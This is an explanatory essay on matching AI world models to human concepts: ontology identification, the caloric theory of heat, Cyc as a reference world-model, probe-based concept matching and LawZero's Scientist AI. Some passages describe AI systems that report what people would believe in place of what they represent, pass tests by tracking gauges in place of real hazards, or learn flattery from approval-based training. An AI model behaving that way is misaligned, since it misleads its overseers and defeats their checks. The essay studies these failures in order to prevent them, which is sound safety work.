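# Grounding AI world models in human-verified facts and interpretable concepts

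## The problem of matching a machine's model of the world to ours

A world model is whatever inside a system represents how the world is and how it changes, so that the system can predict. A driver who brakes before a ball rolls into the road relies on one. A chess program that works out where the pieces will stand after a move has a small one. Researchers dispute the extent to which the neural networks behind current AI systems have one. Grounding a machine's world model means making its parts correspond, in a known way, to things people have concepts for, such as temperatures, bridges, infections or lies. Current methods of training AI systems do not guarantee that correspondence.

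### World models that people write and world models that machines learn

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives and pick the best one before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik to SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. SHRDLU used a model of a tabletop that its programmer had written by hand. Because the programmer had chosen and named the model's parts, a person could look up what the program represented about any block. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them.

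Learned models came later. A neural network uses a long list of numbers to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its predictions and shifts each number slightly to reduce that error. No step labels what a number represents. If the network comes to represent pyramids, the representation may be spread over thousands of numbers in a format that nobody chose, and an engineer can print out every number without learning which ones have to do with pyramids. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) noted that programmers can usually understand a model they designed, but not necessarily one that a machine has learned from experience. The problem has persisted as models have grown. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the makers of the newest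 models do not know exactly how the models think.

A good predictor may not even contain one coherent model. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions between points in Manhattan, and its directions were nearly perfect. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have made the detours easy, so the network had presumably learned something more like a patchwork of local rules. This one navigation model is limited evidence for Quanta Magazine's 2025 conclusion that generative AI systems in general learn "bags of heuristics", which also predates the strongest current systems. The experiment does show that accurate output is weak evidence about a system's internal model.

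*Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that a predictor could in principle be a giant lookup table, with a stored answer for every possible input. Such a table would contain no concepts to find. It would be too large to fit in the universe, but the possibility shows that any general method for finding human concepts inside a predictor has to assume something about how the predictor arrives at its answers.

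### Ontologies, and how they fail to line up

An ontology here means the set of things, properties and relations that a person or system uses to model the world. A shopkeeper's ontology includes customers, prices and debts. Software engineers also use the word for a document that lists such terms, but a person or a neural network can have an ontology that nobody has written down. Human ontologies overlap a great deal, which is why one person can ask for a chair and another will fetch the right object.

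An ontology mismatch occurs when a machine's ontology has no simple correspondence with the human one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, argues that the subject covers many problems of unequal difficulty. Some arise when one model describes in detail what another describes coarsely. The coarse description may reduce neatly to the detailed one, correspond to many different detailed ones, or have no translation at all. Other problems concern the physical or social context that gives a term its meaning.

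Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a machine's world model correspond to given human concepts. The article *Ontology identification* illustrates the difficulty with diamond, chosen because it has a precise definition: carbon atoms, each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. If a program predicts, bit by bit, what a webcam will record, we know what its outputs mean because they have to match the camera's signal, but we do not know what anything else in it means. Even if the program contains a model of the surroundings accurate to the atom, we have no general rule for working out the number of diamonds in the room from its internal states.

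Suppose instead that the programmers had fixed the format in advance, so that every carbon atom appears as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. Counting diamond is then trivial, because the machine only has to look for a 6 followed by exactly four 6s. But the machine must describe everything in those terms, even if the world turns out to consist of nuclei and quantum fields. The article argues that the format would probably fail long before the machine discovered any new physics, since it would stop fitting once the machine found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A more detailed model also raises questions that the original concept didn't have to settle. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it should count as carbon when counting diamonds depends on what we care about, which further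 physics won't determine.

De Blanc worked through a case small enough to solve. A simulated agent starts with a model in which it stands in a corridor of four locations. It can step left or right, and its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The evidence then favours a model with five locations, and the problem is to work out which old location each new one corresponds to.

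De Blanc looks for a translation under which either model can stand in for the other. Translating a location from the new model into the old, using the old model to predict the result of a step, and translating that result back should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The search is for a translation φ from new to old and a translation ψ back such that ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀, where T₀ and T₁ are the old and new tables of step probabilities. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc scores the misfit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best of ten runs matched each end of the corridor with the corresponding end and divided the new middle location almost evenly between the two old middle ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

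This method solves a very small version of the problem. De Blanc described it as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It also requires both models to be explicit tables of states with input from the same sensors, and a trained network does not come with such a table.

### An example from physics

People have changed their own ontologies, and the history of heat is a well-documented example. From the 1780s physicists and chemists explained heat as caloric, a massless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and that nothing can create or destroy. Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, credits the concept with organising the field for some 70 years. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics*, summarises the standard account, in which Rumford's cannon-boring experiments of 1798 destroyed the basis of the theory by showing that work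 can create heat. James Joule measured the rate of conversion accurately only half a century later. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius built a theory on the conservation of energy instead of the conservation of heat, and physicists came to understand heat in terms of the motion of molecules.

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" remained the same concept through two deep changes in the theory around it. Molecular theory allowed physicists to define temperature by the motion of particles. Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical account of entropy then allowed another definition, which also covers systems where the molecular one does not apply. On Norsen's view, these were discoveries about a single property, so somebody who asked for the temperature of a bath in 1750 asked the same question as somebody who asks today. This example is at least a difficulty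 for philosophers such as Paul Feyerabend, who denied that concepts keep their meaning when scientists redefine them.

The concept of heat split twice. According to the textbook by Semat and Katz (1958), people thought until about 1750 that bodies at equal temperatures contained equal amounts of heat. The chemist Joseph Black separated temperature from quantity of heat, partly by thinking about boiling water. In lecture notes quoted by the American Physical Society, he reasoned that if water at its boiling point needed only a little more heat to turn entirely to vapour, it would explode with the violence of gunpowder. It does not, so it must take in a large quantity of heat as it boils, even though its temperature stays the same.

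A century later, physicists also split the concept of the "amount of heat in a body". Wang, in *Clausius’ thermodynamics, the logical conclusion of the conceptual differentiation of caloric*, describes how caloric was divided into energy, entropy and heat between about 1850 and 1865. In textbook thermodynamics, bodies no longer have a heat content, because "heat" now means only energy that passes between bodies due to a difference in temperature, as Fuchs, D’Anna and Corni (2022) explain in *Entropy and the Experience of Heat*. They argue that entropy comes closest to what people picture as an amount of heat, something that sits in bodies and flows between them. So an old question such as "how much heat does this stone contain?" could be translated as a question about the stone's energy or its entropy, but neither is quite what the questioner meant. Energy can enter the stone as work as well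 as heat, and entropy, unlike caloric, is not conserved, because friction produces more of it.

The later theory of heat dropped the fluid. A calorist could ask how strongly the particles of caloric repel one another, but that question has no counterpart in the later theory. Yet some results that scientists reached with the fluid in mind still hold, including the theory of the speed of sound and Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction. Philosophers disagree about why. Stathis Psillos has argued that the successes did not depend on beliefs about a material fluid; Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that those beliefs were central to them. Historians cannot agree on which parts of the theory produced these results even with the calorists' own books, in plain French and English, and we have no such books for a neural network.

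### Why safety depends on the match

People use human concepts to state instructions, goals, questions and tests, so these work as intended only if the machine's world model has something that corresponds to those concepts.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and is instructed to keep toxic fumes away from the workers. The instruction presupposes that part of the system's world model tracks fumes and workers. If the model tracks only gauge readings, the system could instead follow a nearly equivalent instruction to keep the gauges in range, and nobody would see a difference until a gauge failed. Asking the system whether there is a leak raises the same problem, because the component that answers might be a direct translator, which reports what the machine's world model represents as true, or a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the same gauges would believe. Tests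 are of limited help, because a system that tracks gauges will pass whenever inspectors stage a leak that the gauges register. A goal can also become undefined if the model's ontology later changes, as a goal about atoms would in a model that no longer contains any.

A readable ontology would make much of this easier to inspect. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how engineers can use explicit ontologies to record where a goal came from, what authority it has and what evidence would show that the system has met it, so that people can detect conflicts and unauthorised changes. According to the same survey, an ontology cannot determine which values a system should adopt. Matching concepts helps people say what they want and check what they got, but they still have to choose the right goals.

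### What counts as a correct answer

To check whether a machine's concepts match ours, we need cases where we already know the answer. Ground truth is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct for training or testing. A human-verified dataset is a collection of statements or labelled examples that people have checked. Ground truth can come from measurement, from proof or computation, or from human judgement. The history of heat includes a case where each of these gave a wrong answer.

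Measurements fail when the instrument responds to something besides the quantity of interest. The earliest thermometers were open to the air, so they responded to both atmospheric pressure and temperature, and Saslow notes that people often called them "weather-glasses". Averaging more readings from such a device does not remove the error. Fixing it took a different device, the sealed thermometer, which appeared by the 1630s.

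A proof or computation can be correct at every step and still carry a false premise into its conclusion. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the heat in a gas as a function of its pressure and volume alone, but the heat a gas takes in depends on the path by which it reaches that pressure and volume. Rechecking the algebra would not have exposed the mistake. The results did not reveal it either, because the premise supported a theory that Saslow calls recognizably modern, if incomplete.

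A less obvious weakness of human judgement is that people may answer a different question from the one they were asked. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although "our senses judge differently". His evidence was imperfect too, because his thermometer predated the sealed kind. A poll would not have helped, because everyone who puts a hand in the water makes the same judgement. Norsen denies that the senses were mistaken. How warm something feels depends on its temperature, material and motion, and on the warmth of the hand, so people were accurately reporting a different quantity. Similarly, when people labelling data for AI systems are asked whether an answer is true, they may faithfully report that it sounds convincing.

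Verification also takes place within an ontology. If careful chemists had compiled a human-verified dataset in 1790, its figures for how much ice a given body melts as it cools might still serve well today. Its statement that heat is conserved would be false, even though it would have passed every check the chemists knew how to make with the calorimeter. Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace were more cautious in 1783. They used the conservation of heat in their equations but declined to say whether heat was a fluid or a form of motion.

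Researchers have proposed four main ways to make a machine's world model match human concepts. The first is to build a reference world-model, a large model of human knowledge that people can read and check, and compare the machine's learned model with it. The second is to train a predictor on data that separates verified facts from mere claims. The third is to write the machine's world model itself in an explicit form that people can check. The fourth is to train human concepts into neural networks or search for them there after training. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether machines and people arrive at the same concepts, whether grounding in facts that people can check extends to facts that they cannot, whether safe behaviour follows once the concepts match, and whether any of this can be ready before much more capable systems arrive.

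## Building a reference model of human knowledge

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes building the biggest and best open-source reference world-model, with a clear label on every concept. He expects future AI systems to build world models of terabytes or more, including concepts that people have never thought of and could understand only after years of study, if at all. Engineers searching such a model for "infection" or "honesty" would be more likely to find them if they already had an orderly account of what those words mean and how they connect to everything else.

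Byrnes first suggested building a reference world-model in 2021, as a way to spend a lot of money on AI safety. Somebody could pay the company Cycorp to release Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that its staff had been writing by hand since 1984. In his January 2026 revision, Byrnes has no special attachment to Cyc and would prefer machine learning if it can do the same job better and cheaper. He never thought Cyc would lead to human-level AI, but the decades of work on it are good evidence of what a reference world-model would contain and cost.

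### What Cyc contains and what it cost

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started work on Cyc with Mary Shepherd. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the knowledge they wanted it to contain: you have to be awake to eat; you cannot remember events that have not happened yet; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader already knows them.

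Lenat believed that a machine could not learn to read without this knowledge. Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and enclosures can tell which kind of pen is meant in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". Language models now handle sentences like these routinely, so Lenat was too pessimistic when he argued that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such cases. The example still shows why a reference world-model needs more than a list of words.

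Cyc's developers wrote its facts in an extended version of predicate calculus, the standard language of mathematical logic. For example, "you have to be awake to eat" could become ∀x (Eating(x) → Awake(x)), or "for any x, if x is eating, then x is awake". A program can combine such statements to derive conclusions that nobody typed in. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes this as a classic approach whose basic concept Aristotle and Leibniz would have found familiar.

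The team had tried a simpler format that listed each object's properties. It was awkward for statements that relate three things at once, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for statements about what somebody believes or wants. Many modern knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between pairs of things, have a similar limitation.

As Byrnes understands it, Cyc also has a separate term for each sense of a word, even when a word has dozens. Cyc's developers did not have to invent a term for everything, though. They could write LiquidForm(nitrogen), for instance, instead of adding a term for "liquid nitrogen".

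Most of the facts have exceptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but you can't see noses in the dark and you can see a heart during heart surgery. At first the team gave each statement a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They switched to treating statements as true by default and weighing the arguments for and against a conclusion. They also assigned each statement to one or more contexts with stated assumptions, such as that the people involved are healthy and the lights are on. A reference world model would need something similar. Otherwise, a machine that correctly predicts that nobody can see a nose in a dark room could be judged to have misunderstood noses.

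According to Lenat, Cyc had taken about 100 person-years by 1995 and contained roughly 100,000 basic concepts and a million handwritten statements. Liu's *Cyc*, an independent history, gives totals after 40 years of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The two sets of figures are compatible, implying 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 over the whole project. Liu's totals also imply an average cost of about $7 per rule. However, the two counts may not cover the same things, because Lenat's million excludes millions of statements that Cyc had inferred and stored.

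Lenat thought the number of statements in Cyc was a misleading measure of its knowledge. Cyc had terms for about a thousand occupations. One general rule stated that any two occupations are more or less separate unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand more rules classified each occupation, as in "surgeons are doctors". Together these rules replaced a million others, such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A database with all million rules would be far larger but contain no more knowledge.

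Lenat hoped that Cyc would have enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to start learning by reading, although he recalled that he and Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence, a situation made worse by Cycorp's secrecy. Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the company Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and show the reasoning behind each choice. In finance, the system flagged possible insider dealing after it found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years before. It had inferred that people who sit together know each other, a step that a human reviewer can read and question.

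Liu's verdict is mainly about Cyc as a thinking machine. A reference world-model needs to do much less, because another system makes the predictions and the reference only has to be correct and readable. Cyc's secrecy is a more relevant problem, since researchers can't use a reference they can't inspect. Outside academics also found Cyc difficult to use, and buying the database would not by itself fix that. OpenCyc, a free spin-off, eventually shut down.

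### Three uses for a reference world-model

One use for the reference model is to give an AI system a starting point for training, which the system would then add to. Byrnes expects that the systems he studies, which would learn roughly as brains do, would by default learn their world models from scratch. A commenter on the 2021 suggestion similarly proposed seeding a learning system with mathematics, a dictionary or two and a collection of other knowledge that it would believe less firmly, then letting it make its own entries.

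At first, the developers would know what every part of such a model meant. Training would then change the connections between the parts and add new, unlabeled parts. An entry called "honesty" might gradually come to represent something else. The system might also find a more efficient way to represent honesty and stop using the entry, as in the earlier example of the machine whose programmers had fixed a format for carbon atoms. Starting from such a model would therefore make the early stages of training easier to follow, but engineers would still have to check later what the labels meant.

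The reference could also supply a list of concepts to monitor. Byrnes imagines training a very large number of small classifiers, similar to what researchers call probes, that would each detect whether the machine's current thought relates to one concept. He starts with 30,000, one for each word in the dictionary, and then suggests using Cyc's hundreds of thousands of labelled concepts. He speculates that even ten million classifiers might add only 1% to the computation required, though he says only that he doesn't know this to be impossible. Programmers would use the outputs for testing and debugging, not to reward the system.

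The reference model should have a separate term for each sense of a word. Byrnes gives the example of "friend" in the Quaker sense. If the people labelling the training examples use one label for both Quakers and close companions, the resulting classifier will respond to both, and a programmer who sees it activate will not know which meaning it has detected.

The third and most ambitious use is to match the reference to the machine's world model by comparing their internal structure. Byrnes takes some encouragement from unsupervised machine translation, in which a program learns to translate between two languages without example translations. "Dog" relates to "bark" and "leash" in English much as "chien" relates to the corresponding words in French, and with enough such patterns a program can line up the two vocabularies. Perhaps parts of two world models that match in structure also describe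 the same things.

Byrnes expects at best a fuzzy match between the reference world-model and an AI system's own, with several entries in one corresponding to several in the other and gaps in both. He does not see how to get from there to a proof about what the system is trying to do, and claims only "the faintest glimmer of hope". The approach has an advantage over attempts to define everything in terms of objects in three-dimensional space, because a reference world-model can also include honesty, daytime and the efficiency of solar cells. Byrnes's funding pitch, *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, proposes a related tool that would automatically match entries in the reference with latent variables in a language model such as GPT-3. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers to help explain what it observes. Even a partial and fuzzy match would help, according to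 the pitch.

### How the matching could work

Byrnes described the matching only in outline. Engineers would link something in the machine to a concept in the reference, then check "somehow" that the machine agrees with the reference's facts. The example below uses invented numbers to show one way to do this.

Suppose engineers want to find the concept of an animal pen in a system that predicts what will happen next in a video. They start by collecting 1,000 labelled clips, half of which show a pen. They run the system on every clip, record which of its internal variables are active, and find two whose activity differs noticeably between clips with a pen and clips without one.

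| | Variable A | Variable B |
|---|---|---|
| Active when the clip shows a pen | 460 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Active when the clip shows no pen | 40 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Facts about pens that it fits | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

With these numbers, the correlation equals the difference between the two rates of activity, which for A is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. A perfect match would score 1 and an unrelated variable would score about 0. A has the higher score, so the engineers propose a link between A and "animal pen".

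The engineers then check A against the 20 facts that the reference attaches to animal pens. One is that a pen is still there after the animals leave, but A switches off when the last sheep in a clip walks out through the gate. Another is that pens do not move. When the engineers switch A on by hand during a clip of an empty field, the system predicts that something in the field will soon walk away. A closed pen should also keep animals in one place, but switching A on does not stop the system from predicting that the sheep will scatter. A fits only 7 of the facts, including that pens are common on farms.

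Variable A evidently represents livestock. Nearly every pen in the clips had animals in it, so the examples could not separate pens from livestock. The engineers would have noticed the problem sooner if they had included empty pens and roaming sheep, but they would have had to think of those cases themselves. With a long list of facts, people can find such cases without thinking of them first.

The engineers looked at the system's predictions instead of just asking it whether pens wander about, because the component that answers might be a human simulator. A human simulator could give 20 correct answers about pens without revealing anything about A.

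Variable B does much better, but it still fails two tests. It might represent enclosures in general, including car parks. The machine might have the right concept but a false belief about it. The two facts might be defaults that do not hold in the clips the engineers chose, or the reference might be wrong. A reference from 1790 would have included the conservation of heat, and a machine that understood modern physics would have failed tests for disagreeing with it. A failed test shows engineers where to investigate, but not whether the machine or the reference is wrong.

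The test also needs enough facts. Suppose a variable unrelated to pens has a 50% chance of fitting each fact by luck. Its chance of fitting at least 18 out of 20 is about 1 in 5,000, so if the engineers search through a million variables, about 200 unrelated ones would pass. With 40 facts and the same pass mark of 90%, the expected number drops to about 0.1. The correlation step would already have removed most of the candidates, which lowers these numbers. But facts about pens overlap, so a variable that fits one by luck is likely to fit others, which raises them.

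Lenat's figures for 1995 work out to ten handwritten statements per basic concept. A statement usually mentions more than one concept, so the typical concept probably had more than ten facts attached to it, but some must have had very few. With only ten facts, about a thousand in a million unrelated variables would still get a perfect score. This is a good argument for a large reference world-model, if the added statements are new facts about each concept. Adding even a million rules like "surgeons are not masons" would help little.

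So far the engineers have tested one link at a time. The facts also connect concepts to each other, so a wrong link for "pen" will conflict with facts about "sheep", "gate" and "fence". The engineers could therefore look for the whole set of links that satisfies the most facts, which is roughly what matching by structure means. They might then need fewer labelled examples, but they would still need some. If we swapped "left" and "right" throughout our common-sense knowledge, most of it would remain true. Structure alone might therefore not reveal which was which, but a few labelled pictures would.

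Even a successful search would leave much of the machine's world model unexplained, because it looks only for counterparts of human concepts. If the machine has developed a concept that people lack, the reference has no entry for it, and the engineers will not find it this way.

### Whether language models could write the reference

The main objection in the 2021 discussion was cost. Byrnes had guessed that Cyc would cost tens of millions of dollars, based on an unchecked figure of $5 million for Cycorp's annual revenue. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen multiplied that revenue by five to get a price of $25 million. Gwern argued that most of what the money bought would be useless or would quickly lose its value, and that the same amount could pay for a lot of work with existing language models. Gwern pointed to 2021 research by Peter West and colleagues on extracting common-sense knowledge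 from such models. Another commenter thought that nothing really useful had come of Cyc and would not have paid much for access to it.

Byrnes replied that he would welcome a good reference world-model however it was made. But he did not understand how an automatically generated one would get clear and unambiguous labels, which he called "really the key ingredient". He had assumed that people would need to write hundreds of thousands of labels. Gwern answered that failing to get knowledge out of a language model does not show that the knowledge is absent, and that models had already proved useful for generating knowledge graphs.

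Gwern's side of this argument looks stronger now than it did in 2021. A current language model can easily explain the difference between a Quaker Friend and a close companion, and Byrnes's 2026 revision allows that machine learning may be the better way to build the whole reference model. But besides writing a clear label, the language model has to use it in the same sense across millions of statements, and someone has to check whether it did.

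Checking a language model's statements would take a lot of labour. Suppose a model writes 100 million statements and 5% of them are false. By checking a random sample of 1,000, people can estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but they will not know which five million statements are false. If a person could check statements ten times as fast as Cyc's staff produced them, checking all 100 million would take nearly 700 person-years, or about a third of the labour that went into Cyc. Other programs could do some of the checking, but people would then need to know how reliable those programs were.

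How much the errors matter depends on what the facts are used for. Scattered errors do little harm to matching. If one of the 20 facts about pens is false, the right variable will typically still score 19 and stand out. Systematic errors are worse. If the language model confuses two senses of "pen", the list will mix facts about enclosures with facts about ink, and perhaps no variable in the machine will fit it.

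A language model that writes the reference may have learned from much the same text as the machine that engineers want to examine, and may have picked up the same misconceptions. The engineers could still find the machine's concept of a pen, and the shared misconceptions might even make this easier. But they could not treat agreement between the reference and the machine as evidence that the shared beliefs are true. A reference that serves as ground truth needs support from measurements, proofs or human checks that do not depend on the model that wrote it.

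### How much the project would help

Byrnes gives the project three stars out of five in his list of research priorities. He is not very confident that any of the three uses is both realistic and extremely important. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that future developers would not use even a superb reference world model, or would find it only marginally better than a mediocre one. He gives five stars to the more general problem of proving anything at all about what the parts of a learned world model mean, though he allows that it may be intractable. Other researchers want a large, readable world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world, so that a separate program could use it to prove that the system meets a precise specification of acceptable outcomes. Byrnes's reasons do not overlap with theirs, but he counts theirs as a further argument for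 doing the work.

The pen example gives some support to his worry about a mediocre reference. Going from 20 facts to 40 cut the expected number of false matches from 200 to about 0.1, and going from 40 to 400 could hardly improve on that. A modest reference might therefore do nearly as well as a superb one for everyday concepts. The benefits of a larger reference would come mainly from rarer concepts and finer distinctions between similar ones.

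Researchers could test this without buying or building anything large. In 2021, one commenter suggested training a model on the small parts of Cyc that were already public to estimate what the rest was worth. Researchers could also try the matching procedure on an existing language model with a few hundred concepts, giving some concepts ten facts and others forty, to see whether the additional facts eliminate incorrect links inferred from the correlations.

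## Training a predictor on data that separates verified facts from claims

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build a predictor whose variables are named in ordinary language from the start. Engineers could type "this patient has an infection" and get back a probability, without having to search the predictor for the concept of infection. LawZero calls the design Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, conceived the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of it, but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

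Naming a concept does little to guarantee that a network's answers are about that concept. For example, a network could learn to answer questions about infection by predicting what a doctor would write in the patient's notes. LawZero hopes to prevent this by changing the form of the training data and the training objective.

### Turning text into records of facts and claims

Language models start by learning to continue text written by people. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues see two problems with this. First, people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how they pursue goals. Second, much of what people write is false. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, a model trained on it would tend to repeat them.

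Contextualization, which LawZero earlier called truthification, rewrites the training data so that each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said or wrote something, and when and where. Such a record can be true even if the statement is false, as when Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would appear in the data only as something that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025. The predictor can also learn from text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

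The sorting process records anything that is not clearly a fact as a communication act. This default makes sense because mistaking a claim for a fact does much more harm than the reverse. If the process records a real measurement as a claim, the predictor loses some information. If it records a claim as a fact, the predictor should treat the claim as certain, and no later evidence can lower its probability. If the process handled a billion records and wrongly recorded one in a thousand as a fact, a million claims would enter the data as certainties. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checks on data quality.

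LawZero's examples of facts are looser than its definition. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement and counts scientific laws among the sources of such statements. Bengio and colleagues use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although they also want to treat scientific theories that people communicate as claims. Both statements are true, but each is a conclusion from many measurements, and chemists in 1790 would probably have also counted the conservation of heat as a verified fact, which was later disproved.

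Someone has to decide what counts as a verified fact before anyone can build a process to separate facts from claims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making an AI system honest only requires a different training objective and a different way of processing the data. That processing, called contextualization, is so far a list of requirements in the paper rather than a finished algorithm.

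### How the Predictor weighs a claim

The central component, the Predictor, works with statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Each statement is a variable that is either true or false. The Predictor's output Q(y | x) is the probability it assigns to statement y, assuming x is true. In LawZero's example, the output for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 might be 0.05.

Training should bring Q close to a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ. The starting point is a prior P₀ over possible causal models of the world, which favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning P₀ on the dataset Dₙ of n contextualized records gives Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ) and shifts probability towards the causal models that made the records likely. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly for a realistic dataset, so the Predictor can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers approximate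 these probabilities regardless of their consequences, though an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

Suppose a drug maker publishes a press release which says that its new drug works. The contextualized dataset records that the maker said so. Whether the drug works becomes a latent variable, and we can start it at even odds. Makers tend to praise their drugs either way, so suppose they would publish such a press release with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drug works is now

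(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

Then a laboratory tests the drug and gets a favourable result, which had a probability of 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. The dataset records this verified measurement as a fact, and the probability becomes

(0.60 × 0.8) / (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86.

The measurement has a larger effect than the press release because a drug that works is four times as likely as a useless one to get a favourable result, but only one and a half times as likely to get a favourable press release. The result is certain, but the drug might still be useless, since useless drugs sometimes do well in tests.

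A model trained to continue press releases instead learns how likely the maker is to write that the drug works. The table compares the two quantities, assuming the maker's wording depends on whether the drug works but not on the laboratory's result.

| What the laboratory found | Probability that the drug works | Probability that the maker's press release says it works |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.50 | 0.75 |
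| Favourable result | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Unfavourable result | 0.20 | 0.66 |

A model that imitated press releases perfectly would therefore recommend the drug about two times in three even after a bad test. Developers of commercial chatbots correct many such habits with further training. LawZero objects that this training rewards answers for pleasing people, which encourages flattery and may encourage worse behaviour. LawZero also cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes the model more likely to reproduce it.

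The Predictor would have to learn numbers like 0.9 and 0.6 from other drugs whose makers' claims somebody later tested. It would also have to learn which sources are independent. If ten websites carry the press release and the Predictor counts each copy as separate evidence, the probability that the drug works rises to 0.98 before any laboratory has tested it, instead of staying at 0.60 as it would if the Predictor recognised the copies. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that adding many contextualized flat-Earth claims would only improve a model's understanding of the people who make them. That holds if the model has learned that repeating a claim adds little evidence for it. The model could learn this from the names and dates in the records, but contextualizing the claims does not guarantee that it will.

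Moral claims raise a different difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on whether a given person said "torture is wrong", which keeps the dataset neutral. They do not claim that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth, if there is one. According to LawZero, the Predictor could predict whether an action violates a moral principle while remaining indifferent to the principle.

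### The Explainer and the meaning of its statements

Outside mathematics and laboratory science, nearly all the data would consist of communication acts. A network trained on them could become very good at predicting what people say but get almost no training in estimating what is true. Bengio and colleagues address this with a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that might help to answer a question. Whenever a record contains a claim that x, the Explainer must propose "x is true". The Predictor then assigns each proposed statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they account for the records. The network would therefore be trained to estimate whether a drug works even where the data contain only claims that it does.

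The Explainer is also useful after training. If a user asks whether next year's large trial of the drug will succeed, the Explainer might propose the statement "the drug works". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.86, and puts the chance of a successful trial at 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it does not. Averaging over the two cases gives 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.1 ≈ 0.70, and the user can read the intermediate statement to see where that number came from. If the Predictor had answered 0.95 directly, without the Explainer, at least one of the numbers would have to be wrong, and the training objective would penalise the mismatch. For harder questions, the system would sample several sets of latent statements and average the results.

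Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer, which they call the generator, does not have to be trustworthy. They compare it to a powerful but untrusted prover who supplies an argument for a limited but trustworthy verifier to check. The comparison works well for false steps in an argument but less well for omissions. If the Predictor's probabilities were exactly right, a missing consideration would do no harm, because the average would already account for it. But if the probabilities are only approximate, an Explainer that never mentions a drug's side effects could lead to answers that neglect them.

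The network also has to use the statement "the drug works" to mean that the drug works. The wording doesn't prevent the network from using it to mean "experts would say that the drug works", which would make the Predictor a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because it explains more. A single variable for whether the drug works helps to predict test results, patients' recoveries and the claims of doctors writing in different languages, whereas a variable for expert opinion mainly helps to predict what experts say. Adding a hidden second meaning would also make the model more complicated, and the prior favours simple models.

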